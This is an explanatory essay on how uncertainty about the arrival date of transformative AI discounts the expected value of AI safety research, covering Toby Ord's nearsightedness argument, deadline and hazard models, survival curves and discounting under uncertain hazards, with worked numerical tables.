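# Nearsightedness and arrival-date discounts on the value of AI safety research

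## What nearsightedness and arrival dates do to the value of research

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it prepares for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation. This research can help only if people can use it when transformative AI arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. A project may still be unfinished by then. It may also have begun so early that the researchers could not yet tell what the problem would look like and worked on the wrong one. Both possibilities lower the expected value of the research, but they call for different remedies.

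Suppose a researcher must choose between a one-year project to build a better test for a fault that today's AI systems already show and a ten-year project to develop a theory of how such faults arise. If she knew that transformative AI was thirty years away, she could compare the projects on their merits, and if she knew it was three years away, she could drop the longer one. She doesn't know when it will arrive, so she has to assign probabilities to the possible dates.

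### Turning dates into a discount

Her probabilities for the possible arrival dates make up her *arrival distribution*, which people in the field usually call her "timelines". Suppose she gives 5% to each of the next ten years, 25% to the decade after that, and 25% to everything later. Adding up the probabilities through time t gives the chance that transformative AI has arrived by then. The *survival probability*, S(t), is the remainder, the chance that it has not arrived by time t.

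| Time from now (t) | Chance of arrival by t | Survival probability S(t) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 5% | 95% |
| 5 years | 25% | 75% |
| 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| 20 years | 75% | 25% |

The *maturation lag*, L, is the time from the start of a piece of research until its results are usable. It can be much longer than the research itself, because other people have to read the result, check it and build it into real systems. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two projects have lags of one year and ten years. The short project then has a 95% chance of being ready in time, and the long one has a 50% chance. Their *arrival discounts* are the chances that they won't be ready in time, 5% and 50%.

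That comparison is unfair to the long project because ten years of work ought to yield more than one year does, but it also favors the long project by ignoring that the researcher could spend the same ten years on ten short projects, most of which would be ready earlier. It is fairer to compare value per *research-year*, one year of work by one researcher. Ten short projects in a row have chances of 95%, 90%, 85% and so on down to 50% of being ready in time, so on average 7.25 of them make it. The ten-year project has a 50% chance, so to match them it would have to be worth 14.5 short projects if she finished it before arrival, which is 45% more per research-year. That is a real handicap, though a smaller one than an even chance of being too late might suggest.

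(The table also contains a *hazard rate*, the chance of arrival in a given year if it has not happened before. Here it climbs from 5% in the first year to about 9% in the tenth.)

All this assumes that arrival has a date, but that date is blurry. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) offers some markers: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, or that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the pace of technological progress. He chose this threshold because plans that come to fruition after it will probably suffer heavy disruption. One commenter objected that the markers could fall years apart and that each is vague. Ord agreed, but replied that even with a precise definition, such as AI able to do 99% of remote jobs, one would still have to guess how that date relates to the one by which the safety work has to be done.

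### Ord's case for waiting

The idea of the other loss comes from an older essay. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, dated July 2014, asks when people should do different kinds of work against existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Ord imagines a woman who believes AI is the largest such risk and spends a decade working to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI was not the most serious risk, that her part of the AI problem was not the critical one, that mainstream AI researchers were about to do the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more than research. In any of these cases, she has wasted some of her decade. Ord does not blame her for failing to know the future, but he thinks she left herself needlessly open to bad luck, because she could have waited and chosen with better information.

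Ord argues that people are nearsighted with respect to time. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what work would help to address it. Other things being equal, a unit of labour is therefore worth more the later it comes. Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

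That figure is a guess, which Ord supports with reasons but no data. Not all of those reasons involve nearsightedness. Working on the wrong risk does, but research can also lose value because it duplicates what others would have done anyway, or because it does by hand what later tools would make easy (a reason he adds near the end of the essay). These last two problems could affect even someone who understood the risk perfectly in 2014.

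Still, later events have given the central point some support. *Broad Timelines* notes that nine years before 2026 there were no large language models and no transformers, the network design behind those models. Anyone who tailored safety work to the AI systems of 2014 chose systems that did not become the leading ones.

### Why some work should come early all the same

Ord did not conclude that everyone should wait. He set four effects against nearsightedness.

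Course setting means checking whether an effort is headed in the right direction and correcting it if not. A wrong course does more harm the longer an effort stays on it. Ord gives the example of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. The movement might be building up specialists in one particular risk when it needs people who can work on many.

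Self-improvement covers lasting gains in capacity that need little upkeep. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near its end, because there are more years left to use it. Organisations gain similarly when they become more efficient or less likely to collapse.

Growth means spending labour now to have more of it later. Money earned from an early hour of work can be invested, and at a few per cent a year after inflation it will buy twice as much in two or three decades. Recruiting people to the cause can bring much faster growth for a while, because recruits bring in more recruits. Ord thought one early hour might well produce a hundred later ones. He expected this growth to level off once the people easiest to reach had joined, and he warned that growing too fast may change a movement's values or make it fall apart.

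Work has serial depth when its stages have to follow one another, as the floors of a skyscraper do. Adding people cannot shorten such work much, so it needs an early start. Ord was least sure of this effect. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how the benefit of starting early compares with the danger of working on the wrong problem. But serial depth may be the most important effect for the researcher with the ten-year theory. If the theory takes ten years however many people join her, hiring cannot make up for a late start. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes the related point that something is lost by putting off all the work that is useful mainly if arrival is late, such as developing a strong AI safety community in China.

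Ord concluded from these effects that, in the decade after 2014, people should put more into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks to later decades. Money, political influence and committed supporters are good to gather early because they stay useful when priorities change. He thought growth or course setting could plausibly be worth ten times as much if done early, so by his guesses timing can greatly raise or lower the value of work.

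Ord allowed for exceptions. Some early research is necessary to learn whether a risk is credible at all, or to earn the academic standing that will later attract many more researchers. A movement with nothing concrete to show would also struggle to raise funds and keep its members. But in his account, these reasons still rest on course setting and growth. The research is valuable mainly because it helps later work, and its findings are almost a by-product.

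In a later note, Ord added a different kind of reason, which he credited to his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the danger comes early, few people will have worked on it, so each extra research-year will be more valuable. This supports doing specific research early for its own sake, as a hedge against the danger coming early.

### The dates behind the 2014 argument

How much weight nearsightedness deserves depends on how far off arrival is. Ord relied on Müller and Bostrom (2016). *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* reports their 2012 and 2013 survey, which asked four groups of experts when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Of the 549 people asked, 170 replied (Ord gives 174). The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 overall and 2050 among respondents from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors. Ord took this to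 mean that most of the risk was still 25 to 35 years away, which he called a long time.

The median respondent also gave a one-in-ten chance of arrival by 2022, only eight years after the essay. Ord's original argument used the middle of the distribution and overlooked its early end, where a slow project may not finish in time. Cotton-Barratt's point partly corrects this.

The medians have moved since. The research group AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers about a more demanding standard, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in answers from late 2024. The latest median is therefore close to the year Ord used, but the time left until then has roughly halved. Ord's own median is 2038,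 according to Robert Wiblin's summary of a 2026 interview. Some forecasters expect much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will likely come in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By Ord's reasoning, having less time left weakens the case for waiting.

### Two losses with opposite remedies

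Nearsightedness lowers the value of work done too long before transformative AI arrives, while the arrival discount lowers the value of work that matures afterwards. Suppose a researcher starts on a theory today that will take ten years to develop. If transformative AI comes in three years, she is close enough to it to see the problem well, but she has time to finish only about a third of the theory. If it comes in forty years, the theory will have been ready for thirty, and it may describe a kind of AI system that nobody builds any more. If it comes in twelve years, she probably loses little to either discount.

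A researcher can reduce the loss from nearsightedness by waiting, or by gathering flexible resources in the meantime, and can reduce the arrival discount by starting now or choosing a faster project. Each remedy can make the other loss worse. Under the distribution above, delaying the ten-year project by one year lowers its chance of being ready in time from 50% to 47.5%, so the delay is worthwhile only if the better view she gains in that year at least makes up for that loss.

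After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord believed there was no time to write another. *Broad Timelines* applies the arrival discount to that decision. A book needs about five years to have its effect, and Ord sees about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so a new book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise give it. That loss is small compared with the tenfold loss he had allowed for nearsightedness, but the cases differ because the tenfold figure concerned specific research on a danger decades away.

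People use "nearsightedness discounting" loosely for both losses, which can lead to advice that is exactly backwards. When someone's expected arrival date moves closer, her slow projects lose more value to the arrival discount, but her present work loses less to nearsightedness. From here on, "nearsightedness" is used only in Ord's sense, to mean the loss from working on a threat whose shape is still unclear, and "arrival discount" means only the loss from work maturing too late.

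A single formula can hold both. Let V be what a project would be worth if it were ready in time and perfectly aimed, let p(t) be the chance of arrival in year t, and let r(t) be a *relevance factor*, which is 1 when today's work is as well aimed as work done just before arrival and smaller when it is not. Then

expected value = V × the sum of p(t) × r(t) over all years t later than L.

If r(t) is always 1, the sum equals S(L), and only the arrival discount remains. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) also uses separate terms for the probability of early arrival and the relevance of present work.

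To combine the two losses, we can keep the researcher's distribution and assume that work she begins today has a relevance of 1 if arrival comes within ten years, one half if it comes in the decade after, and one tenth if it comes later. The one-year project then keeps 60% of its value, down from 95% with the arrival discount alone, and the ten-year project keeps 15%, down from 50%. Nearsightedness reduces the slow project's value proportionally more because that project has value only if arrival comes after ten years, when work begun today is less relevant.

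The example undervalues the slow project in at least one respect, since it fixes the researcher's aim on the first day. A researcher who can change direction in year five, when she can see the problem more clearly, will lose less. It may also be wrong to count unfinished work as worthless. The 2025 post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand even a very incomplete research agenda to capable AI systems, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study.

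## Deadline models and the chance that research is ready in time

Suppose the researcher with the ten-year theory learned that transformative AI would arrive exactly D years from now. In the simplest *deadline model*, she gets the theory's full value, V, if its maturation lag, L, is shorter than D, and nothing if L is longer, because people can't use the theory in time. Her theory is worth V if arrival is eleven years away and zero if it is nine. Ord reasons this way about a European or international alternative to a dominant national AI programme in Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He sees no point in trying to build one in Europe if arrival is two years off, but thinks building one could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years off.

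### Making the date uncertain

The researcher doesn't know D, so she has to work out what the theory would be worth for each possible arrival year and weight that value by the year's probability. As before, p(t) is the chance of arrival in year t. Every year up to L contributes p(t) × 0, and every later year contributes p(t) × V. Since V is the same in all the later years, she can take it outside the sum:

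expected value = V × the sum of p(t) over all years t later than L.

That sum is the chance that arrival comes after L, which is the definition of S(L). So

expected value = V × S(L).

To calculate her arrival discount, she needs no yearly discount rate, only one point on her survival curve.

So only the probability of arrival before L lowers the expected value of her project. Suppose two forecasters both give a 20% chance of arrival within five years. One puts the remaining 80% in the following decade, and the other puts most of it in the second half of the century. Their medians are decades apart, but both should discount the value of a five-year project by 20%. Likewise, someone whose median moves from 2060 to 2045 has no new reason to worry about finishing a five-year project in time unless her probability of arrival within five years has also risen.

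The loss therefore also can't be larger than the chance of arrival before L. A researcher who drops every five-year project because AI might arrive in three years treats early arrival as certain. This is much of why Ord objects to the general advice to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two.

A researcher who is unsure of her lag can average S(L) over the lags she thinks possible. In the earlier example, the chance of arrival is 5% in each of the next ten years. If a project is equally likely to take three, five or ten years, its chance of being ready in time is 85%, 75% or 50%, depending on the lag, and the average is 70%. If she had assumed a lag of five years, her estimate would have been 75%.

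Projects can also pay off in stages, each with its own chance of being ready in time. If half the value of the ten-year theory comes from a partial result in year three and the rest comes at the end, the theory keeps 67.5% of its value, compared with 50% if everything depends on the final result. Publishing usable pieces along the way therefore reduces the discount with little extra effort, at least when a theory has such pieces.

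### What goes into V

The formula makes the strong assumption that V is the same whatever year transformative AI arrives. Forethought separates the probability of each arrival scenario from what it calls leverage, the good a person can expect to do if that scenario happens. When leverage varies between scenarios, the share of expected value lost by being late can be larger or smaller than the probability of being late.

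Suppose there is a 20% chance that advanced AI arrives before a project is ready, and that the project would do twice as much good in those early-arrival cases as in later ones if it were ready in time. Missing the early cases then makes the project worth a third less than an identical one that was ready at once. If the project would instead do 1.4 times as much good in the later cases as in the early ones, the loss is about 15%.

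These sums are only illustrations, but Forethought's estimates suggest that the second case is realistic. In a note it calls rough, Forethought estimates that a future without AI takeover would be 30 to 50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2035 rather than by the end of 2027, so preventing a takeover would be worth more in the later scenario. But it also finds it plausible that experienced people who can start direct work now could reduce the risk by so much more in the 2027 scenario that their work would be worth more there.

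Ord has a similar caveat. He expects AI safety to be more neglected now than later, which gives direct work done now an extra multiplier. He thinks this multiplier sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late, so it can be a reason to choose a quick project even if the slow one is very likely to be ready in time.

V also depends on what other people do. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* is about how a funder should spend to get enough research done in time. If safety requires a fixed amount of research, a project can finish on time and still achieve nothing because the total falls short. In the model in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a philanthropist's spending instead adds to a stock of safety research and influence over AI development, and a larger stock gradually raises the chance of a good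 outcome, with diminishing returns. One small project adds a little to that chance, so V can stand for its average contribution. This fits most research better, since few people would claim that their own project will determine the outcome.

### Ord's book

Ord's 80% figure for a new book corresponds to L = 5 and S(5) = 0.8 in this formula. In *Broad Timelines*, he gets the five-year lag by adding up the time to plan the book, find a publisher, write it and wait for publication, plus a year or more for it to have enough influence.

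Ord now thinks he overestimated the strength of his earlier argument that there was no time for another book. The mistake is easy to make because "the book may come out too late" is true whether the chance of that is 20% or 80%. But the book would be worth four times as much at 20%, because it would be four times as likely to come out in time.

Ord had the same worry before he wrote *The Precipice*, but that time he went ahead. The book came out in time, and people who work on the largest risks tell him it inspired them to do so. Their reports are some evidence that a book can have a high V. They are weak evidence about S(L), because an author with an even chance of being too late would still have met the deadline half the time.

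There is still a one-in-five chance that Ord spends years on a book and then, as he puts it, kicks himself. Wiblin's summary lists choosing a plan to minimise regret, rather than to maximise impact, among the mistakes Ord sees most often. Feeling foolish would be unpleasant for Ord, but the formula already includes the cases in which he would feel that way, so lowering his estimate of the book's value again because of them would count the same loss twice.

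### How much better a slow project has to be

Someone considering writing a book could usually spend the same years writing essays or advising a government, and some of that work would be useful sooner. Suppose a fast project matures after F years and a slow one after L years, and let S(t) be the chance that work maturing after t years is ready in time. The two projects have the same expected value when the slow one, if finished in time, is worth S(F)/S(L) times as much as the fast one.

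The comparison is simpler if the fast project is sure to be ready in time. Let p be the chance that arrival falls after the fast project matures but before the slow one does. The slow project keeps a share 1 − p of its value, so it must be 1/(1 − p) times as valuable as the fast one to break even. The figures in the table come from this formula, not from any forecast.

| Chance p that arrival falls between the two | Share of its value the slow project keeps | How many times as good it must be |
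| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 1.11 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 20% | 5 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 |

(If the fast project might be late as well, p has to be the chance that arrival beats the slow project *given* that the fast one was ready. With the earlier distribution, a ten-year project has to be 95/50, or 1.9, times as good as a one-year project. If it also takes more labour, she should compare the two per research-year.)

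The multiplier rises slowly at first. The bar should be 1.11 if p is 10% and 1.43 if p is 30%, and most researchers' guesses about how valuable their projects are will be off by more than that difference. But if two people disagree about whether p is 80% or 90%, one should set the bar twice as high as the other.

Lateness alone causes a tenfold loss, the size that Ord guessed for nearsightedness, only if there is a 90% chance that transformative AI arrives before the slow project matures. Some people hold views that would justify the bottom row of the table. *Broad Timelines* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in early 2025 that AI systems comparable to a country of highly intelligent people would almost certainly exist by 2030. If "almost certainly" means 90%, and if such systems would count as transformative AI, a five-year project begun in 2026 has at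 most a 10% chance of being ready in time. It would have to be at least ten times as good as a project that is ready immediately.

A long project might be worth starting even if advanced AI is likely to arrive before it is finished. In the interview, Ord accepts that the risk of early arrival could take a fifth or even half off what a five-year project is worth, but he thinks that having ten or a hundred times the impact would easily make up for this. Even with a 90% loss, a project with a hundred times the impact of a shorter one would still have ten times its expected value.

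The weak point is that people may not be able to recognise such projects in advance. Ord's best example is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher Will MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give more to charity. More than 10,000 people have joined, and he thinks it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also mentions AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was trying to found when Ord first met him ten years ago and that now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord picked both examples after they had succeeded. For someone founding an organisation today, V should be an average that includes the organisations that fail.

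In *Broad Timelines*, Ord also makes a more modest guess that if a person's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after she took arrival dates into account. He reasons that the best option is often several times better than the next one.

His forecasts allow a rough check of this guess. He gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years, and his median is about twelve years away, so his chance of arrival within ten years should be between 20% and 50%. A project with a lag of five to ten years would need to be between 1.25 and 2 times as good as one that is ready at once. If lateness were the only consideration, "half the time" would imply that the typical best option is less than twice as good as the best quick alternative, which seems low compared with "several times better". Ord may be including the extra value of neglected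 work done now, which would raise the bar for slow projects. But when the second-best option is also slow, the discount lowers the value of both and may not change their order. He reports no data on how people's options compare, so his guess deserves little confidence.

The multiplier helps one person choose between two projects, but a community also has to decide how to divide its people among many projects. Ord compares this to a town near a volcano where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect it in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks to divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. It should also start on the earthworks, or it will have wasted the time if the eruption comes late. He wants the safety community to make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible arrival date. He doesn't think each person has to prepare for all of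 them, so someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years can take it while others work on what would be needed next year.

### When late work still has value

All these figures treat late work as worthless. Ord expects arrival to disrupt plans badly if they mature afterwards, but a disrupted plan may still achieve something. Let k be the share of its value that a project keeps if it is late. The project is worth V with probability S(L) and kV with probability 1 − S(L), so

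expected value = V × [S(L) + k(1 − S(L))].

Ord gives no value for k, but with 0.3 as an illustration, his book keeps 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.86, or 86%, of its value, and the loss falls from 20% to 14%. His 80% is therefore the lowest figure consistent with his forecast, unless a late book would do harm.

For a project that will probably be late, k matters much more. If the chance of being late is 90%, a project with k = 0.3 keeps 37% of its value, compared with 10% if late work were worthless. To match a fast project that is sure to be ready, it has to be only 2.7 times as good, or 3.3 times as good if it is certain to be late. In general, lateness can't reduce a project's value tenfold if late work keeps more than a tenth of its value. Slow research is therefore nearly worthless only if it will almost certainly be late and late work has almost no value.

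For some work, the second belief is reasonable. Ord calls transformative AI "the deadline for alignment", where alignment means giving AI systems the aims their makers intend. A theory of how to do this is no use if AI with the wrong aims has already taken over, and it adds little if developers have already got the aims right by another method. Late alignment research matters only if the problem is still open after arrival, for instance because people still control powerful systems that they don't trust. A campaign for a treaty against building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) has a similar deadline, since it loses most of its point once somebody has built it.

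Other work has no such deadline. Wiblin's summary lists institutions for a world with little work left for humans among the slow projects worth doing. Such institutions would do most of their good after arrival, so finishing them a few years late might lose only the benefits from those years. For this work, k could be close to 1, and the arrival discount would nearly disappear.

Alignment research could have some extra time if AI took a while to change the world. Ord compares a new superintelligent system to an extremely bright graduate, who would still be applying for entry-level jobs. He guesses that the system might need six months to twenty years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

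How much this helps late work depends on what the researcher was forecasting. If her arrival distribution is for the first superintelligent system, the delay gives her more time. If it is for Ord's transformative AI, the forecast already includes the delay, and raising k as well would count it twice. Ord is also talking about professional experience. A system too inexperienced to run a large company might still do great damage, so I expect the delay to help research on economic policy more than research on alignment.

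A deliberate pause would also give late work more time. Bostrom (2026) models the best timing for superintelligence, judged by people's own interest in living longer and better lives. For many settings of his model, the best strategy is to move quickly to AGI (roughly, AI with human-level general ability) and then pause briefly before full deployment. If researchers could still use their results during a pause of g years, a project up to g years late would keep its full value, and S(L) would become S(L − g). With the earlier distribution, a one-year pause raises a five-year project's chance of being ready in time from 75% to 80%. But a brief pause helps only work that is nearly finished, and Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

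A warning before arrival could also help. The Center on Long-Term Risk's model allows for a "fire alarm" shortly before AGI. A researcher who heard one could stop extending her theory and spend the remaining months making her existing results usable. How much she could save would depend on her progress, so k should be higher for a project in its last year than in its first.

Forethought's scenarios still give a reason to keep k low for alignment work. Forethought expects that the later AI research is automated, the more slowly AI will improve afterwards. In its 2045 scenario, people might have time before superintelligence to use a lot of human-level AI labour, some of which could go into finishing slow projects, but they would have little time in its 2027 scenario. A five-year project can be late only if arrival comes within five years, which is when Forethought expects the least time between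 arrival and superintelligence. The researcher should therefore set k by imagining an early and probably fast transition, even if she thinks a late and gradual one is more likely.

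## Hazard models and how they differ from deadlines

With a deadline model, a forecaster assigns probabilities to the dates when transformative AI might arrive. She might find it easier to estimate the risk for each year, such as the chance that it arrives in the sixth year from now if it hasn't arrived in the first five. A *hazard model* starts from these estimates, and the yearly risk works as a yearly discount rate on slow research.

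The yearly risks can be calculated from the probabilities for all the dates, and vice versa. The deadline and hazard approaches give different advice mainly because people simplify the first to a single date and the second to a constant yearly rate.

### From a yearly risk to a survival curve

Let f(t) be the density of arrival at time t, meaning the chance per year that arrival falls then, as seen from today. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per year of arrival at time t *given* that it has not happened before. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a chapter of his course notes at Princeton, shows how the two are related. The chance of arrival in a short interval of length d just after t is f(t) × d. To find the chance given that nothing has happened so far, one divides by S(t), the chance that nothing has happened so far. Dividing by d as well turns the result into a rate:

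h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

The researcher with the ten-year theory gave 5% to each of the next ten years, so her density is a steady 5% a year. Her hazard also starts at 5%, but at the five-year mark it is 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%, because only 75% of her probability is left by then. "Five per cent a year" is therefore ambiguous. After ten years, a steady density of 5% leaves a 50% chance of no arrival, while a steady hazard of 5% leaves about 60%.

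Since S(t) falls at the rate f(t), the hazard is also the proportional rate at which S(t) shrinks, which is minus the slope of its logarithm. S(t) starts at 1, so adding up the hazard from today gives

S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

where H(t) is the accumulated hazard, the integral of h from 0 to t. A project worth V × S(L) under the deadline model is therefore worth V × exp(−H(L)).

The median arrival date is when H(t) reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. So a forecaster with a ten-year median expects a total hazard of 0.69 over those ten years, but she might expect most of it in the first two years or in the last two.

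If transformative AI might never arrive, S(t) levels off above zero. Rodríguez explains that the formulas still work, although the average waiting time no longer exists. He warns that the hazard among cases where the event eventually happens is always higher than the hazard among all cases. This matters for forecasts that are conditional on AI arriving. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance that it never arrives, and a median of ten years if it does, a ten-year project has a 60% chance of being ready in time, not 50%.

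### A constant hazard is a discount rate

If the hazard is the same in every year, H(t) is simply h × t, and

S(t) = exp(−ht).

This is the formula for discounting at a constant rate h. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) explains it with a blackbird that waits beside a bush for the raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may come first and eat them all. If the crows are equally likely to come at any moment, with hazard r, then berries that will be worth V when they ripen at time T are worth exp(−rT) × V to the blackbird now. A researcher whose theory will be ready in L years faces the same risk, with transformative AI in place of the crows.

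Setting S(t) to one half gives the median:

median = ln 2 / h.

A ten-year median corresponds to a constant hazard, h, of 6.9% a year, a five-year median to 13.9%, and a thirty-year median to 2.3%. These are continuous rates, so at 6.9% the chance of arrival within any one year is 6.7%. The average wait is 1/h, which is 14.4 years when the median is ten, because the small chance of a very late arrival raises the average.

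Economists first used survival probabilities in this way for people's own lives. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, weighted the enjoyment a person would get at each age by the chance of living to that age. *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, a later paper, discounts future enjoyment only by this chance.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) extends the idea to human extinction. If humanity faces a constant risk M of dying out in each period, a benefit one period later is worth 1 − M times as much. Growiec and Prettner find that a person's own risk of death matters less if she cares about her descendants, who can enjoy what she does not live to see. With a constant population, births make up for deaths, and M is the only source of discounting left. Nobody can insure against extinction by having children, because it leaves no descendants.

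Research projects face both individual and shared risks. If one researcher falls ill, a colleague may be able to finish her theory, but the arrival of transformative AI would cut off every unfinished project at once. Spreading money over fifty ten-year projects therefore protects a funder well against illness but not at all against early arrival. To protect against early arrival, the funder has to include some shorter projects.

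Growiec and Prettner also work out the case where everyone knows the date of extinction. The discount for extinction then disappears for everything before that date, however close that date is. This is the same as a fixed deadline, with no loss before the date and a total loss after it. So the yearly discount in a hazard model comes from not knowing the date.

Their main conclusion is that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become less patient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. They allow an exception if people believe a particular measure would lower the risk. But measures to prevent extinction are normally supposed to lower the risk, so the exception covers most of the cases that matter here. They also treat M as given, and their equations include no spending on prevention.

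For safety research, a higher hazard mainly makes slow prevention worse relative to fast prevention. If the hazard doubles from 6.9% to 13.9%, a ten-year project's chance of being ready in time falls from 50% to 25%, while a one-year project's chance falls only from 93% to 87%. The paradox applies more strongly to V. If humanity still faces large dangers every year after surviving the arrival of AI, the future that safety research protects is likely to be shorter, and the research is worth less.

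Growiec and Prettner report that macroeconomic models typically use a discount rate of about 5% a year, and that a review of experiments on individuals found an average of about 33%. A constant hazard with a ten-year median therefore discounts slow projects a little more than the usual macroeconomic rate does, and far less than the experimental average.

### Five forecasts with the same median

The table compares five forecasters who all give ten years as their median. Each entry is the chance that a project with a given maturation lag will be ready in time.

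| Arrival distribution | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed date | 100% | 100% | on the boundary | 0% |
| Rising hazard (Weibull, shape 2) | 97% | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Constant hazard | 87% | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Lognormal (sigma 1) | 95% | 76% | 50% | 24% |
| Mixture of a high and a low hazard | 79% | 63% | 50% | 39% |

If arrival is fixed at ten years from now, a ten-year project started today would finish exactly at arrival, and the modeler has to decide by convention whether that counts as in time.

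In the second row, the hazard is proportional to elapsed time. It is 1.4% a year after one year, 7% after five, 14% after ten and 28% after twenty. This suits a forecaster who thinks that AI researchers still have a series of problems to solve and are getting steadily closer. She thinks arrival in the next two years is very unlikely, so quick projects lose almost none of their value. But if AI hasn't arrived by the tenth year, she expects it soon, so a twenty-year project is very unlikely to finish in time.

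With a constant hazard, the chance of being ready halves every ten years. The risk is as high at the start as it is later, so a two-year project loses 13%, compared with 3% under the rising hazard.

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This suits someone who thinks her estimate may be wrong by some *factor*, so that arrival in half the median time is as likely as arrival after double that time. With a sigma (the spread of the bell curve) of 1, she gives a 24% chance to arrival within five years and the same chance to arrival after twenty. Her hazard starts near zero, reaches about 8% a year around the sixth year and then declines slowly. Her short projects therefore do almost as well as under the rising hazard, and her twenty-year projects do about as well as under the constant hazard.

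The last forecaster gives a 40% chance that existing methods lead quickly to transformative AI, with a hazard of 30% a year, and a 60% chance that something important is missing, with a hazard of 2.23% a year. The first possibility makes early arrival likely enough to reduce the value of a five-year project by 37%. But if the second is true, there is probably plenty of time, so she gives a twenty-year project a better chance than the other four forecasters do.

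A median tells us only that the chance a project will be ready in time is at least 50% if its lag is shorter than the median, and at most 50% if its lag is longer. The five forecasters would therefore disagree about how much better a twenty-year project must be than a ten-year one. It must be at least 1.3 times as good under the mixture, twice as good with a constant hazard, and eight times as good with the rising hazard.

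The forecasters would also react differently to a quiet period. Suppose five years go by without transformative AI or other relevant news. The forecaster with the fixed date now expects transformative AI in five more years. The median is about six more years for the forecaster with the rising hazard and about nine for the one with the lognormal. For the forecaster with a constant hazard, the median is still ten years away, as it was at the start, so a forecast that moves back a year for every year that passes can be consistent. For the forecaster with the mixture, the median is now 24 years away.

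### When the hazard itself is uncertain

If the last forecaster wanted a single discount rate, she might take the weighted average of her two hazards, which is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 2.23% = 13.3%. At that rate, a ten-year project would keep 26% of its value and a twenty-year project 7%, but her own beliefs imply 50% and 39%.

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, explains the mistake of averaging discount rates instead of discount *factors*, which are the shares of value that remain. He was writing about interest rates for projects whose effects last for centuries, such as measures against climate change. He argued that nobody can know what capital will earn a hundred years from now, just as people a century before him could hardly have imagined computers or airplanes.

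In Weitzman's model, each possible scenario has its own rate r and probability p. After t years, a scenario with a constant rate contributes p × exp(−rt) to the average discount factor. The effective rate at that time is the average of the rates, weighted by these contributions. The contribution of a scenario with a high rate shrinks faster, so that scenario gets less and less weight. Weitzman proves that if the rates in the scenarios are constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to their weighted variance. It therefore falls fastest when the rates are far apart and their weights are evenly balanced. In the very long run, it approaches the lowest rate anyone thinks possible.

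For hazards, the weights are the probabilities that the forecaster should give to each hazard after t years without arrival. A year without arrival has a 74% chance if the hazard is 30% and a 98% chance if it is 2.23%, so such a year is some evidence for the lower hazard.

| Years without arrival | Belief in the high hazard | Overall hazard per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 34% | 11.5% |
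| 5 | 14% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 4% | 3.3% |
| 20 | less than 1% | 2.3% |

The right-hand column is also the discount rate that she should apply today to a little extra delay at each horizon. A one-year delay reduces the value of a project that would be ready now by over 10%, and that of a project twenty years away by about 2%. Weitzman stresses that these low rates apply only when comparing one distant date with another. A comparison with today must also include the high rates of the early years, so the twenty-year project is still worth 61% less than if it were ready now.

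Our estimate of a risk can fall even when the danger itself does not. *Hazard and Survival* gives the example of a tumor that is equally likely to have a 1% or a 3% yearly risk of progressing. After a year in which nothing happens, the overall risk falls from 2% to 1.99%, though only our information about the tumor has changed. The drop is tiny, and the choice of average matters only when the candidate hazards are far apart. If a forecaster is torn between arrival hazards of 5% and 9%, averaging the chances under each hazard gives a ten-year project a 51% chance of being ready, compared with 50% at a flat 7%.

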